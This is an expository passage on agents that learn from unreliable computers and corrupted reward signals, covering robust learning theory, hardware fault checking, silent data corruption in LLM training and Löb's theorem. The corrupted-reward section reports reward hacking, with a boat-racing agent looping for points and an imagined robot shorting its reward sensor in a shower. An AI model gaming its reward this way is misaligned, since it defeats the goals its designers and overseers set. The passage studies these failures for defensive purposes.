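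In Angluin and Laird's model, the noise affects each example independently, which isn't true of a persistent hardware fault. This difference matters less if the learner never repeats an input and the faulty inputs are scattered without any pattern. Each new input then has the same small chance of being faulty, so the errors look random, and the learner can use the rule it has learned to correct the machine. For example, a learner that had noticed that the powers of 1.1 grow steadily would distrust a 0 that came straight after 142. But if the machine got every power above a certain size wrong, the errors would follow a rule too, and the learner might learn that rule instead.

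### Errors chosen by an adversary

An adversary can do far more damage with the same number of errors. Kearns and Li studied this case in 1988 and called it malicious noise. Each example has a probability β of going to an adversary, who knows the learner's algorithm and may replace the example with anything. They showed that if β reaches ε/(1 + ε), no learner can be confident of finding a rule with an error rate below ε, except in trivial classes.

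Suppose, for example, that two rules agree about every program except P, which makes up a tenth of the draws, and that the adversary controls one report in eleven. The other ten are honest, and a tenth of those concern P, so one report in eleven is a true report about P. If the adversary uses all of its reports to give the wrong output for P, the reports about P are split evenly between the two rules' outputs, whichever rule is right. More data therefore doesn't help, and a learner that guesses wrong about P has an error rate of 10 per cent.

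Random flips at the same rate would leave the reports about P mostly true. The adversary succeeds because it can make all its false reports about one program. The harm it can do is still limited. If it controls 1 per cent of the reports, this argument rules out only error rates below about 1.01 per cent. Like the rare errors that random tests miss, these false reports mainly endanger an agent whose plan depends on one program.

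### Corrupted rewards

An agent can discover some false reports by acting on them and losing reward, but only if it can see its true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider agents that can't be sure they see it. In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, and a corruption function turns the first into the second. The agent sees only the observed reward, but its regret depends on the true one. One of their examples is a real program that played a boat-racing game and earned points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that discovers it can make its reward sensor show the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits the sensor.

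If any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 on every turn, as in the two-world argument.

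An agent can still do badly when only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that most states have fairly high rewards. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward. In some classes of environments with no more than two corrupt states, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states the regret is 0.9.

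The first agent fails because it would stay in the shower. The second agent visits every state and settles in the one it ranks highest based on its beliefs. The class includes a world in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while a state that looked poor is the best. Revisiting either state gives the same observed reward, so the agent never discovers the mistake. An agent can therefore fail even when it knows that some reports are false and has a firm limit on how many.

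The agent does much better if it can learn about a state from somewhere else. The house robot, for instance, could go to the kitchen and ask a person whether it should stand in the shower. In this version of the model, the corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on which state the report describes. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn all the true rewards as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If q is 2, five states are enough, because at most two give a false report and at least three give the true reward.

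Under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward goes to zero, provided that the world has no traps. This full learning guarantee holds even if the faults persist forever. It assumes a limit on the number of bad sources, but not on how often each one is wrong. The equivalent for computation would be to run a program on five processors, of which at most two give wrong answers. A design bug shared by all five would break the limit, and the part of the agent that picks the majority answer would still have to work.

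Without a second source, the agent can reduce its losses by choosing at random, as in quantilization. It visits every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above some threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 states, only one of which is corrupt, and rewards are spread at least as favourably as the model requires. With the best threshold, about 0.97, at least 31 states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3 per cent chance of picking the corrupt one. Everitt and colleagues' bound on its average regret is then about 0.06. The agent never learns which state is corrupt, so this regret need not go to zero.

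### A limited total of lies

Another approach limits the total corruption without assuming where it comes from. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study bandits in which an adversary may alter each reward before the learner sees it. The corruption on a turn is the largest change to any action's reward, a number between 0 and 1, and C is the total over all turns. One motivating example is click fraud, in which bots make an advertisement seem unpopular by repeatedly triggering it without clicking on it.

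Ordinary bandit algorithms can fail badly here. One standard method tries all the actions in rotation and permanently drops any action whose average reward is clearly below another's. It makes most of its decisions early, so an adversary needs only a few well-timed lies to make it drop the best action. If the learner knows C, it can protect itself by adding C/n to the margin of error for an action it has tried n times, since lies could have changed that action's total reward by at most C.

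Lykouris and colleagues avoid having to know C by running many copies of the method side by side, some of them slower because they get fewer turns. If C is 1,000, a copy that gets one turn in 1,024 is exposed to less than one unit of corruption on average, so its results are nearly as good as they would be on clean data. When a slower copy drops an action, all the faster copies drop it too.

The regret of this algorithm grows roughly as C multiplied by the regret on clean data. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced the product with a sum. Their algorithm never drops an action. It works in stages of rapidly increasing length and keeps trying apparently bad actions a few times in each stage, using only the results of the previous stage to decide how often. Lies told in one stage therefore have a limited effect on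 later ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most

K · C + ∑ 1/Δ,

where K is the number of actions and the sum runs over all actions except the best, with Δ the difference between an action's average reward and the best action's.

The second term hardly grows with time, so the average regret goes to zero if C grows more slowly than the number of turns. Infinitely many reports may even be false, as long as false reports become rare enough. For bandits, then, true reports are sufficient for a learning guarantee but not necessary. *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists extensions to learners that compare actions in pairs and to groups of learners that communicate, and adds one for systems that recommend ranked lists.

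All of these algorithms need a correct tally of the reports. Lykouris and colleagues' model also assumes that the adversary doesn't know which action the learner will pick this turn, though it may know the probability of each action. If it knew the pick, it could corrupt the report on the best action only when the learner was about to choose that action. The assumption is reasonable for a bot on the internet, but less so for an attacker on the agent's own processor, who might be able to read the random number before the agent uses it.

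### What a constant rate of lies costs

If false reports come at a constant rate, C grows in proportion to time and the average regret may never reach zero. Suppose the two levers, with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, pay either 1 or nothing on each pull. On a tenth of all turns, chosen from those when the better lever would pay and the worse one wouldn't, the adversary swaps the two results in the reports. Both levers then appear to pay 0.6 on average, and the same would be true if their real averages were switched. In at least one of these two cases, the learner spends at least half its turns on the worse lever, so it loses at least 0.1 per turn on average.

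In the same way, lies on a fraction η of the turns can hide a difference of 2η between two levers and make the learner lose an average of η a turn. A larger difference is harder to hide. If the adversary could lie on only one turn in twenty, the levers would appear to pay 0.65 and 0.55, and the learner could still find the better one. The adversary would do better to use all its lies in the first half of the turns, where they could hide the difference completely. The learner's average loss over all the turns would again be 0.05. Gupta and colleagues show that no algorithm can avoid a regret proportional to C in the worst case, for any C up to half the number of turns, even if it is given C.

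The loss is also limited. When an adversary can corrupt each turn with independent probability η, Gupta and colleagues bound the average regret by roughly η plus a term that vanishes. If an agent received a thousand reports a second and one was wrong every seven weeks, as with the median defective processor that Mitra and colleagues tested, η would be about one in four billion. The agent would lose almost nothing, even though the learning guarantee would strictly fail.

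This reassurance holds only if there are no traps. In a bandit, the agent can lose at most 1 on any turn, so a rare false report does little harm. In an environment with traps, the agent may lose everything even when C is only 1.

Regret guarantees also depend on whether regret is measured in reported or true rewards. Some bandit algorithms have an average regret that goes to zero at any level of corruption, as long as regret is measured in reported rewards. In the lever example, the reports show both levers paying 0.6, so the agent's regret by this measure is zero whichever lever it pulls. Gupta and colleagues argue that for problems like click fraud the true rewards are the ones that matter. The same is surely true for an agent with a faulty machine, and such an agent can't measure its true regret from its own log.

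### Hypotheses that allow for lies

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify a limit on how much the machine misreports and leave everything else about the errors open. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove regret bounds for hypotheses of this form, each of which assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. On each turn, nature picks any distribution from the set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. One case they have in mind is a robot working among people whose behaviour it can only partly predict. They don't discuss unreliable computers, but a computer that misreports within limits fits the same description.

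Suppose that on every turn one of two boxes contains a prize worth 1. The machine computes which box it is and reports the result. The agent then opens a box and sees whether it has won. Under one hypothesis, the chance of a false report is never more than 0.1, whatever has happened before. An agent that always opens the reported box then wins at least 0.9 a turn on average. An agent that always opens the other box might win nothing, because every report might be true. An agent that always opens the left box might also win nothing, because the hypothesis allows the prize to be in the right box every time. No strategy has a worst-case average reward above 0.9 a turn.

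Appel and Kosoy measure regret against f, the best worst-case reward per turn under a hypothesis. The regret after T turns is f · T minus the agent's expected total reward, for the least favourable nature the hypothesis allows. Under a second hypothesis, where the chance of a false report is always at least 0.9, the agent should open the box that the machine doesn't name. An agent with low regret under both hypotheses must learn from the prizes which plan works. After that it wins about 0.9 or more per turn, whenever the false reports come, provided their chance stays within the hypothesis's limit.

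This is consistent with the bandit results, in which a constant rate of false reports leaves a regret that never vanishes, because the two kinds of regret use different standards of comparison. An agent that always knew the right box would win 1 a turn, and false reports can still reduce the learner's winnings by 0.1 a turn. Appel and Kosoy's regret doesn't count this loss, because it compares the learner with an agent that knows the limit on false reports but not which reports are false.

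The agent doesn't have to know in advance how often reports can be wrong. Suppose its hypotheses allow wrong reports on up to 1, 10 and 40 per cent of turns, and the machine gives them on 1 per cent, at random. All three hypotheses are true, and the bound holds for each, so in the long run the agent wins an average of at least 0.99 a turn. The designers need only include one limit that holds, and the guarantee is as good as the tightest such limit.

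The learning algorithm works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. The algorithm sets its predictions so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning, so the predictions must come to agree with every true hypothesis. One extra bettor makes money whenever the market overestimates the agent's reward. The market needs this bettor because a hypothesis may specify only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and a prediction of 0.9 agrees with that even if the actual reward is 0.8.

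With 1,000 hypotheses and a failure probability of one in a thousand, the market's total prediction error, on a standard scale, is at most about 14.5, no matter how long the agent runs. The bound on the market's total overestimate of reward grows as the square root of the number of turns. After a million turns it is about 5,400, or about 0.005 per turn.

A second algorithm chooses the actions. On each turn, it looks for one that would either earn nearly as much as the best policy or help to tell the hypotheses apart. For two broad families of problems, Appel and Kosoy prove that total regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, so average regret goes to zero. Their algorithms may take far too long to run. They leave open whether any efficient algorithm can do as well for one of the families, short tasks with a finite number of states.

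They also give a test for whether a class of hypotheses is learnable. It measures how much regret the agent might suffer under hypotheses whose predictions nearly match what it expects to see. The class is learnable if this regret shrinks fast enough as the match is required to be closer, and if the agent can predict well enough. If the regret shrinks too slowly, no algorithm can learn the class. The two-world argument is the extreme case, in which both hypotheses match the evidence perfectly.

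Two of the conditions are hard for a real computer to meet. First, the chance of a false report has to stay within the limit on every turn, given the history so far. Facebook's core might have been wrong on very few inputs overall, but whenever an agent asked for 1.1^53, the chance of a false report was 1. The agent could restore the limit by drawing its questions at random from a large set, but that wouldn't help if it needed the value of 1.1^53.

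Second, the agent calculates its reward from what it observes, so those observations must be correct. In the example, opening the box shows the truth. If the machine also misreported the prizes, the guarantee would cover only the reported prizes, and the agent would face the corrupted reward problem described by Everitt and colleagues. The market must also run correctly, because if the machine updated the bettors' wealth wrongly, a false hypothesis could determine the predictions.

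### Judging reports by their effect on learning

All of these guarantees need a stated limit on the errors. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a learner for situations where nobody can supply such a limit. The learner never observes which of its experiences are reliable, a false experience may look just like a true one, and the learner's beliefs affect what data it collects next. The paper gives an intuitive argument, but no proof, that an algorithm relying only on immediate signals such as reward can settle on false beliefs in some of these situations.

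Their learner monitors itself for signs of trouble by recording how much its policy shifts, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its uncertainty fluctuates. At regular intervals, a clustering program uses these records to sort experiences into a stable group and an unstable one. The learner's trust in an experience is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable group, and the learner scales down the effect of experiences it trusts less. Trust can rise later, so an early mistake in assigning it need not be permanent.

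Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated running robot, replacing 30 per cent of its rewards with random values. Over five runs, the average score rose from 805 to 854 and the worst from 383 to 634. Scores varied by more than 100 between runs, so the improvement in the average could easily be due to chance. The test is also mild, because random replacement shrinks every expected reward by the same proportion and adds a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged, much as in Angluin and Laird's model. A harder test corrupted rewards only in certain states, which can make a different policy look best. In that test the average rose from 1,054 to 1,914, far more than scores varied between runs.

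In another test, the rewards had the wrong sign for the first 30 per cent of training. Trust fell during that period and recovered once the true rewards returned. If the sign had stayed wrong forever, no monitor of this kind could have detected the error, because a world in which those rewards were correct would have produced the same history. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who adapts to the learner may leave no useful evidence in the learner's internal signals.

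They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with some labels wrong for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. Its accuracy recovered to about 98 per cent, but its uncertainty dropped early on and stayed low. They conclude that the network's beliefs never recovered from the bad start. That seems too strong, because a network usually becomes more certain as it learns and stays that way, and they show no comparison with a network trained on correct labels throughout.

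The tests corrupt only what the learner receives, and leave the monitor and the clustering program intact. If an error in an agent's own hardware made its policy look steadier than it was, the agent would put more trust in whatever it was learning from.

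## Checking an unreliable computer with a smaller trusted part

The algorithms for learning from false reports let some errors through but limit the harm. An agent can sometimes do better by catching a false report before acting on it, or by working out the true answer from several doubtful ones. To do so, it needs a trusted part, which is a component we still assume to be reliable when we doubt the rest of the machine. In Kosoy's design, the Learner could be the trusted part and check what the Simulator reports. This helps only if checking an answer takes much less computing than finding it.

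### Three runs and a vote

The simplest protection is to run a program three times and take the majority answer. Suppose the answer is 0 or 1 and each run is wrong with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The vote is wrong only if at least two runs are wrong, which has a probability of

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.0003. Three times the work makes errors more than thirty times rarer.

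How much voting helps depends on whether the runs fail independently. Suppose each run has an error rate of about 0.01, but a tenth of the errors come from a fault that affects all three runs. The vote is then wrong with probability 0.0012, four times as often as when all errors are independent. If all the errors come from shared faults, as they would on Facebook's faulty core, voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

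The calculation also assumes that the voter is perfect. If the component that counts the votes gives the wrong result 1 per cent of the time, the final error rate is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.000298, or about 0.0103, which is slightly worse than a single run with no vote.

### A computer in which every part can fail

In his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (published in 1956), von Neumann asked whether a computer could be reliable even if all its gates sometimes failed, including those that count votes. A gate computes a single 0 or 1 from a few inputs. Without protection, such a machine soon loses its stored data. If a memory cell copies its bit on every cycle and flips it with probability 0.005, the probability that the bit is correct after 500 cycles is only 0.503.

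Suppose three copies of a circuit each have an error rate of η, and the gate that takes the majority fails with probability ε. The output then has an error rate of

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Von Neumann analysed a machine that repeatedly takes majority votes, each of which malfunctions with probability ε. If ε is 0.08, the error rate settles at about 10 per cent. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate approaches one half however accurate the inputs were, so the output becomes no better than chance.

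The limit is much lower for a circuit that does useful work. The inputs of a working gate need not agree, so a single wrong input can make the output wrong, and the gate may triple the error rate it receives. Voting has to reverse this increase after every step. Von Neumann proved that his construction does this when ε is below 0.0073. To keep the final error rate down to 2 per cent, the gates may fail at most 0.41 per cent of the time. But each further step of the calculation triples the number of gates. A calculation of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10^76 gates, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe.

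Von Neumann's other design, multiplexing, needs fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of its wires carry a signal, as a 0 if at most 7 per cent do, and as a malfunction otherwise. Each gate becomes N gates working in parallel, followed by further gates that push the bundle back towards whichever extreme it is nearer. This works if ε, the chance that a gate fails, is below about 0.0107. With ε at 0.005, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions nearly 3 per cent of the time, but a bundle of 10,000 does so only two or three times in ten billion. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of his day, but perhaps possible for something as finely built as a nervous system.

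The wires in each bundle must also change places between stages, in a pattern complicated enough to be effectively random. Otherwise a gate's error can return to the same gate on a later cycle, and the machine keeps repeating the error.

Both designs assume that a gate fails with the same probability at all times and for all inputs. Von Neumann called this assumption unrealistic, and Facebook's core clearly violates it. Multiplexing also still needs a reliable final component, because if one gate produces the machine's output, the output can't be more reliable than that gate. Bundles avoid this limit only while the answer stays spread over thousands of wires, and an agent that has to press one of two buttons must eventually turn the bundle into a single movement.

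Gács (1989) makes a similar distinction in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*. A computer whose parts can all fail needs massive parallelism, because stored information decays unless the machine keeps restoring it. A serial computer needs some part to be exempt from faults, but it isn't obvious which part. The computer scientist Manuel Blum had asked whether a serial computer could work reliably if its stored data were safe and faults affected only its internal state, and Gács judged even this problem technically very challenging.

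### Checking a matrix product

An agent needn't repeat a calculation in order to check it. Suppose the Simulator multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and reports that the product is C. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick test in the 1970s, which the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* counts among the first published uses of randomness in an algorithm. One round goes as follows:

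1. Choose a random column r of n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the two final columns are equal, and reject it otherwise.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the agent rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), so the agent misses the error. Two of the four possible columns r expose the error.

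A correct product always passes the check. If C is wrong, the matrix AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in column j. With every other entry of r held fixed, changing the jth from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two final columns, so that difference can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each round therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, whatever the error, and k independent rounds all miss it with probability at most 2^−k.

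Each round of the test multiplies a matrix by a column three times, and each multiplication takes about n² steps (Raskhodnikova, 2022, *Randomness in Computing*). The ordinary way of multiplying two matrices takes about n³. For n = 1,000, a round takes about three million steps and the full product about a billion. Twenty rounds therefore take about 6 per cent as many steps as recomputing the product, and they miss an error less than once in a million times. Faster ways of multiplying matrices exist, but for large n even the fastest known deterministic method takes longer than the test.

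Unlike random tests with known answers, Freivalds' test can catch a fault that affects only one input, because it checks the product the agent will use. It also weakens the two-world argument. Suppose C is the true product in only one of the worlds, and the agent's checker is sound in both. After twenty rounds, the transcripts from the two worlds differ with probability at least 1 − 2^−20, so the unavoidable chance of error falls from a half to less than one in two million.

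The guarantee doesn't cover a fault that changes A before both the multiplication and the check. In that case the check passes even though the answer is wrong. Real computers also round their numbers, so the two columns seldom match exactly, and a checker that tolerates small differences will miss small errors. When the agent rejects C, it still doesn't know the correct product.

### Getting the right answer from a faulty program

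For some functions, an agent can use a program that gives the wrong answer to work out the right one. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) explains this method, which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised. Its simplest use is for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Let f(x) be the last two digits of 7x, for x from 0 to 99, with all sums and differences likewise cut to two digits. A program P computes f correctly except at x = 12, where it returns 0 every time instead of 84. Running it again doesn't help. Instead, the agent picks a random number r from 0 to 99 and calculates

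P(12 + r) − P(r).

If r is 30, this is P(42) − P(30) = 94 − 10 = 84, which is right. The method fails only if r is 0 or 12, when one of the two calls uses the bad input, so it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.

Suppose P errs on a fraction δ of inputs. Because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input, each call is wrong with probability δ, and both are right with probability at least 1 − 2δ, whatever x is. If δ is below a quarter, the agent can make the answer as reliable as it likes by repeating the procedure with fresh values of r and taking the most common result. With δ at 0.01, three tries reduce the error rate to about 0.0012, and eleven reduce it to below one in 30 million.

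Voting works here even though the fault is persistent, because the randomness comes from r rather than the hardware. The agent never has to rely on the machine's answer to the one question it always gets wrong. The same idea suggests a way to work around the Facebook fault, since 1.1^53 equals 1.1^60 divided by 1.1^7, and 304.48 divided by 1.9487 is 156.25. The proof doesn't extend to this case, because no finite list contains all the powers of 1.1 and computers round them. The core would also have to get both powers right, and the agent would have to do the division and drop the fraction outside that core.

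The agent needs some reason to think that δ is small. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld paired each corrector with a tester, and Warmbrand explains that both can reach whatever confidence the user chooses. For a linear function, the tester draws random values of x and y and checks that P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). If the function is 7x, a program that computes 8x passes this check every time. The tester therefore also checks that P(x + 1) − P(x) = 7 for random x, which the program for 8x always fails. This is a simple example of the coordinated misreporting that logical checks miss. Knowing f(1) is enough to detect it here, because f(1) determines every other value of a linear function.

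### Which functions can be corrected

The method works when the value of a function at any point follows from its values at points that look random. Multiplying numbers, multiplying matrices and taking remainders all have this property. So do polynomials over a finite number system. For a quadratic f, for example,

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r),

so three random-looking calls give the right answer with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991), in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*, extended the theory to polynomials and to functions that a program computes only approximately.

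A table of unrelated numbers can't be corrected in this way, because the other entries give no information about what a wrong entry should be. No one knows such a formula for most programs an agent might want to run, either. An agent simulating a walking robot could correct the simulation's many additions and multiplications one by one, but it would then have to carry out all the remaining steps on its trusted part.

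The corrector also assumes that P's answers don't depend on earlier calls. An attacker who controls the machine could subtract r from x + r to work out which value the agent wanted, then change one of the answers to make the result wrong.

An interactive proof removes both restrictions for many computations. It lets a weak checker question a powerful machine whose answers may be wrong in any way, including ways designed to mislead the checker. Suppose the machine returns S as the sum of a certain quadratic formula in 30 variables over all settings of the variables to 0 or 1. The sum has about a billion terms, far too many for the checker to add up. The machine therefore sends a short polynomial h(t), which should equal the sum when t replaces the first variable and the other 29 still run over 0 and 1. The checker confirms that h(0) + h(1) = S, picks a random number r, and has the machine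 prove that h(r) is right.

If S is false, the machine has to send a false h to pass that test. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the value of the false h at a random t is almost certainly false too, and the next round checks that value. After thirty rounds every variable has been given a value, and the checker evaluates the formula once itself. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near 2^61, the checker accepts a false S with a probability below 10^−16.

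Theorists can turn many kinds of ordinary computation into sums of this kind. The machine must do extra work to produce the proof, and the checker must read the program and its input without error. The proof then shows that a simulation followed its code, but not that the simulation's model of the world is right.

### What goes wrong in real data centres

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues point out in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that most software relies on processors either working correctly or stopping. Their team at Google found a few "mercurial" cores in every several thousand machines that kept running but occasionally miscalculated. The defects affected individual cores rather than whole chips, and a small change to a program could make it much more or less reliable on a given core.

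Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* relays Hochschild's account of one of these faults, in which a core encrypted data wrongly in a way that only the same core could undo. An agent that ran the obvious check, decrypting the result on that core, would have got its original data back and missed the fault.

Meta (2025) estimates that silent corruption affects its hardware at a rate of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. This is close to the rate that Mitra and colleagues estimated for Google. At that rate, if an agent runs a program three times on one device, there is one chance in a thousand that a defective device produced all three answers. If it uses three devices chosen at random, the chance that two or more are defective is only about three in a million. That chance could be higher, because devices of the same design can share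 a bug and devices of the same age may wear out together.

Training a large language model spreads one calculation over thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so even rare defects can affect it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Meta run on 16,000 GPUs in which hardware failed every 2.78 hours and 1.4 per cent of the failures were silent data corruption, or about one case every eight days. It also cites Google, which sees a case every week or two in its training clusters.

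Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance. The same GPU could corrupt job after job, but not every time. When engineers replayed the exact work that had gone wrong, some GPUs repeated the error on every run and others in about one run in a hundred million. A persistent defect can therefore cause errors that look random. In one case, engineers restarted training ten times from the same saved state. The first two runs went wrong, the next two went smoothly, and at least four of the later ones went wrong again at different steps, so the two clean runs didn't show that the fault was temporary.

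Testing the hardware beforehand would have caught few of these faults. Only a quarter appeared before the GPUs entered service, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs, because the errors depended on the data. The designers of an agent like Kosoy's vouch for the Simulator before learning starts, so their evidence for trusting it can go out of date.

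When something looks wrong, ByteDance's system gives two groups of GPUs the same data and compares their results bit by bit. It has to compare different GPUs because the engineers can't assume that any single one is reliable. They also have to remove all other sources of variation, such as the order in which the GPUs add up their results, because otherwise working GPUs would produce different results too. The first stage of the search for faulty hardware slows training by 3 per cent while it runs, and the system has dealt with 40 incidents. Meta describes a similar design that repeats randomly chosen training steps on other machines and halts if the results differ.

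Silent errors can also affect the part of the machine that learns, which the theorems on false reports assume is sound. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a model's training loss, the usual measure of its progress, can stay about the same while its parameters drift from those a sound machine would have produced. Meta warns that training with corrupted updates can appear to progress for weeks or months, though it accepts that training can absorb a limited subset of errors without help.

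*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) tests a defence that requires less computation. A program checks for updates that seem harmful and recomputes the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the damage in experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Recomputing the step on a different device would also guard against persistent faults.

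Some errors matter far more than others. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced faults into the training of two small language models. When a model was processing text, the lasting damage came from faults in the calculation of how much weight each word gives to the words before it. Their method recomputes that calculation and protects the rest with lighter measures, which keeps training close to a fault-free run and adds between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent overhead. Such selective protection requires designers to know in advance where errors do harm.

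### The hardware that does the checking

All these methods move the trust assumption from one component to another, because a voter, a checker and a source of random numbers also run on hardware. But the new component can be much smaller. Multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes about 10^12 multiplications, while twenty rounds of Freivalds' test take about 6 × 10^9. If each multiplication fails independently with probability 10^−13, an error occurs in the product about one time in 10 and in the check about one time in 1,700.

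Most faults in the check do little harm. They make two columns differ that should be equal, so the agent rejects a correct product and has to compute it again. For the agent to accept a wrong product, a fault would have to hide the discrepancy in every round that would have revealed it, or corrupt the final verdict.

This calculation assumes independent faults, but a checker that runs on the same core as the main program may be affected by the same defect, as with the encryption fault. Because the checker is small, it doesn't need a fast processor. Engineers can run it on a slow, simple processor of a different design, which they can test far more thoroughly than a data centre.

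Random numbers need separate care. If the source gets stuck and produces only zeros, some of the methods stop working without any warning:

| Method | What the trusted part must do | Effect of a random source stuck at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Compare three answers | None |
| Freivalds' test | Multiply a matrix by a column three times a round and compare the results | Accepts every product, right or wrong |
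| Self-correction of a linear function | Add once and subtract once per try, then count the results | Returns P(x) uncorrected, if P(0) is 0 |
| Interactive proof of a sum | Check one short polynomial a round and evaluate the formula once | A machine that expects the zeros can prove a false sum |

A random source that gets stuck is easy to detect, but one that an attacker can predict may pass every statistical test. The agent can defend against this by adding the outputs of several sources modulo the number of possible values. The result is perfectly random as long as one source is perfectly random and independent of the others, even if the agent doesn't know which one.

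All of these methods still require some trusted hardware. Von Neumann's point about the last gate applies to whatever component turns the checker's result into an action. If that component fails once in a billion times, earlier checks cannot make the agent's actions more reliable than that. The agent could add another checker to check that component, but the new checker's result would also have to pass through some last component.

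## Whether an agent's reasoning can justify trust in itself

The simplest way for an agent to check its machine is to ask the machine whether it is sound. A sound machine answers yes, but so does one that inverts every yes-or-no answer, because its correct answer would be no. The agent therefore can't use the answer to tell the two machines apart.

Voting and program checkers reduce this problem but don't remove it, because an agent that doubts the component that makes the final decision must use that same component to assess the doubt. Logicians have asked whether a system of reasoning can prove itself correct, and philosophers have asked whether people can have good reason to trust their own minds. Their answers bear on what an agent may reasonably believe about its machine, and so on how much weight it should give its own results.

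### What a proof system cannot prove about itself

Suppose an agent accepts a statement only when it has a proof, and its rules of proof include ordinary arithmetic. To justify trusting its own proofs, it might try to prove, for every statement φ, that if it can prove φ then φ is true. Löb's theorem (1955) rules this out unless the rules are inconsistent. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a system that can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" can also prove φ. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2.

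The proof uses the self-referential sentence L, "if L has a proof, then φ is true". It assumes that the system trusts itself about φ.

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. From this and L it can prove φ.
2. The system trusts itself about φ, so if φ has a proof, φ is true.
3. Together, these steps show that if L has a proof, φ is true. That is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
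4. Since L has a proof, φ is true, and the system has proved φ.

The steps need only three assumptions about the agent: it accepts the consequences of what it accepts, it can tell what it has accepted, and it accepts the theorems of its own logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, make the same assumptions. Those logics become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. This happens even in a logic that assumes only that the agent's beliefs don't contradict each other, not that they are true. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

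Löb's theorem still matters for a real machine, which can search only for short proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for searches with a length limit and applies it to programs that read each other's code. One of these programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the limit is high enough, two copies of DupocBot find the proof and cooperate, because finding it leads them to cooperate and so makes its conclusion true. This doesn't carry over to hardware, because expecting a faulty gate to work doesn't repair it.

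### Why this limit is not a hardware fault

Löb's theorem applies even to a system that never makes a mistake, so an agent learns nothing about its hardware from being unable to prove its own soundness. Only an inconsistent system can prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that found such a proof would have to conclude that its rules were inconsistent or that its machine had made an error in the proof. Even a legitimate proof about the agent's rules would cover only the rules as written, because no theorem of arithmetic can establish whether a particular processor core follows them.

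Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that a system that is both accurate and trusted must fail on some problems that a person can easily solve. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and it is trusted if people assume that it is accurate.

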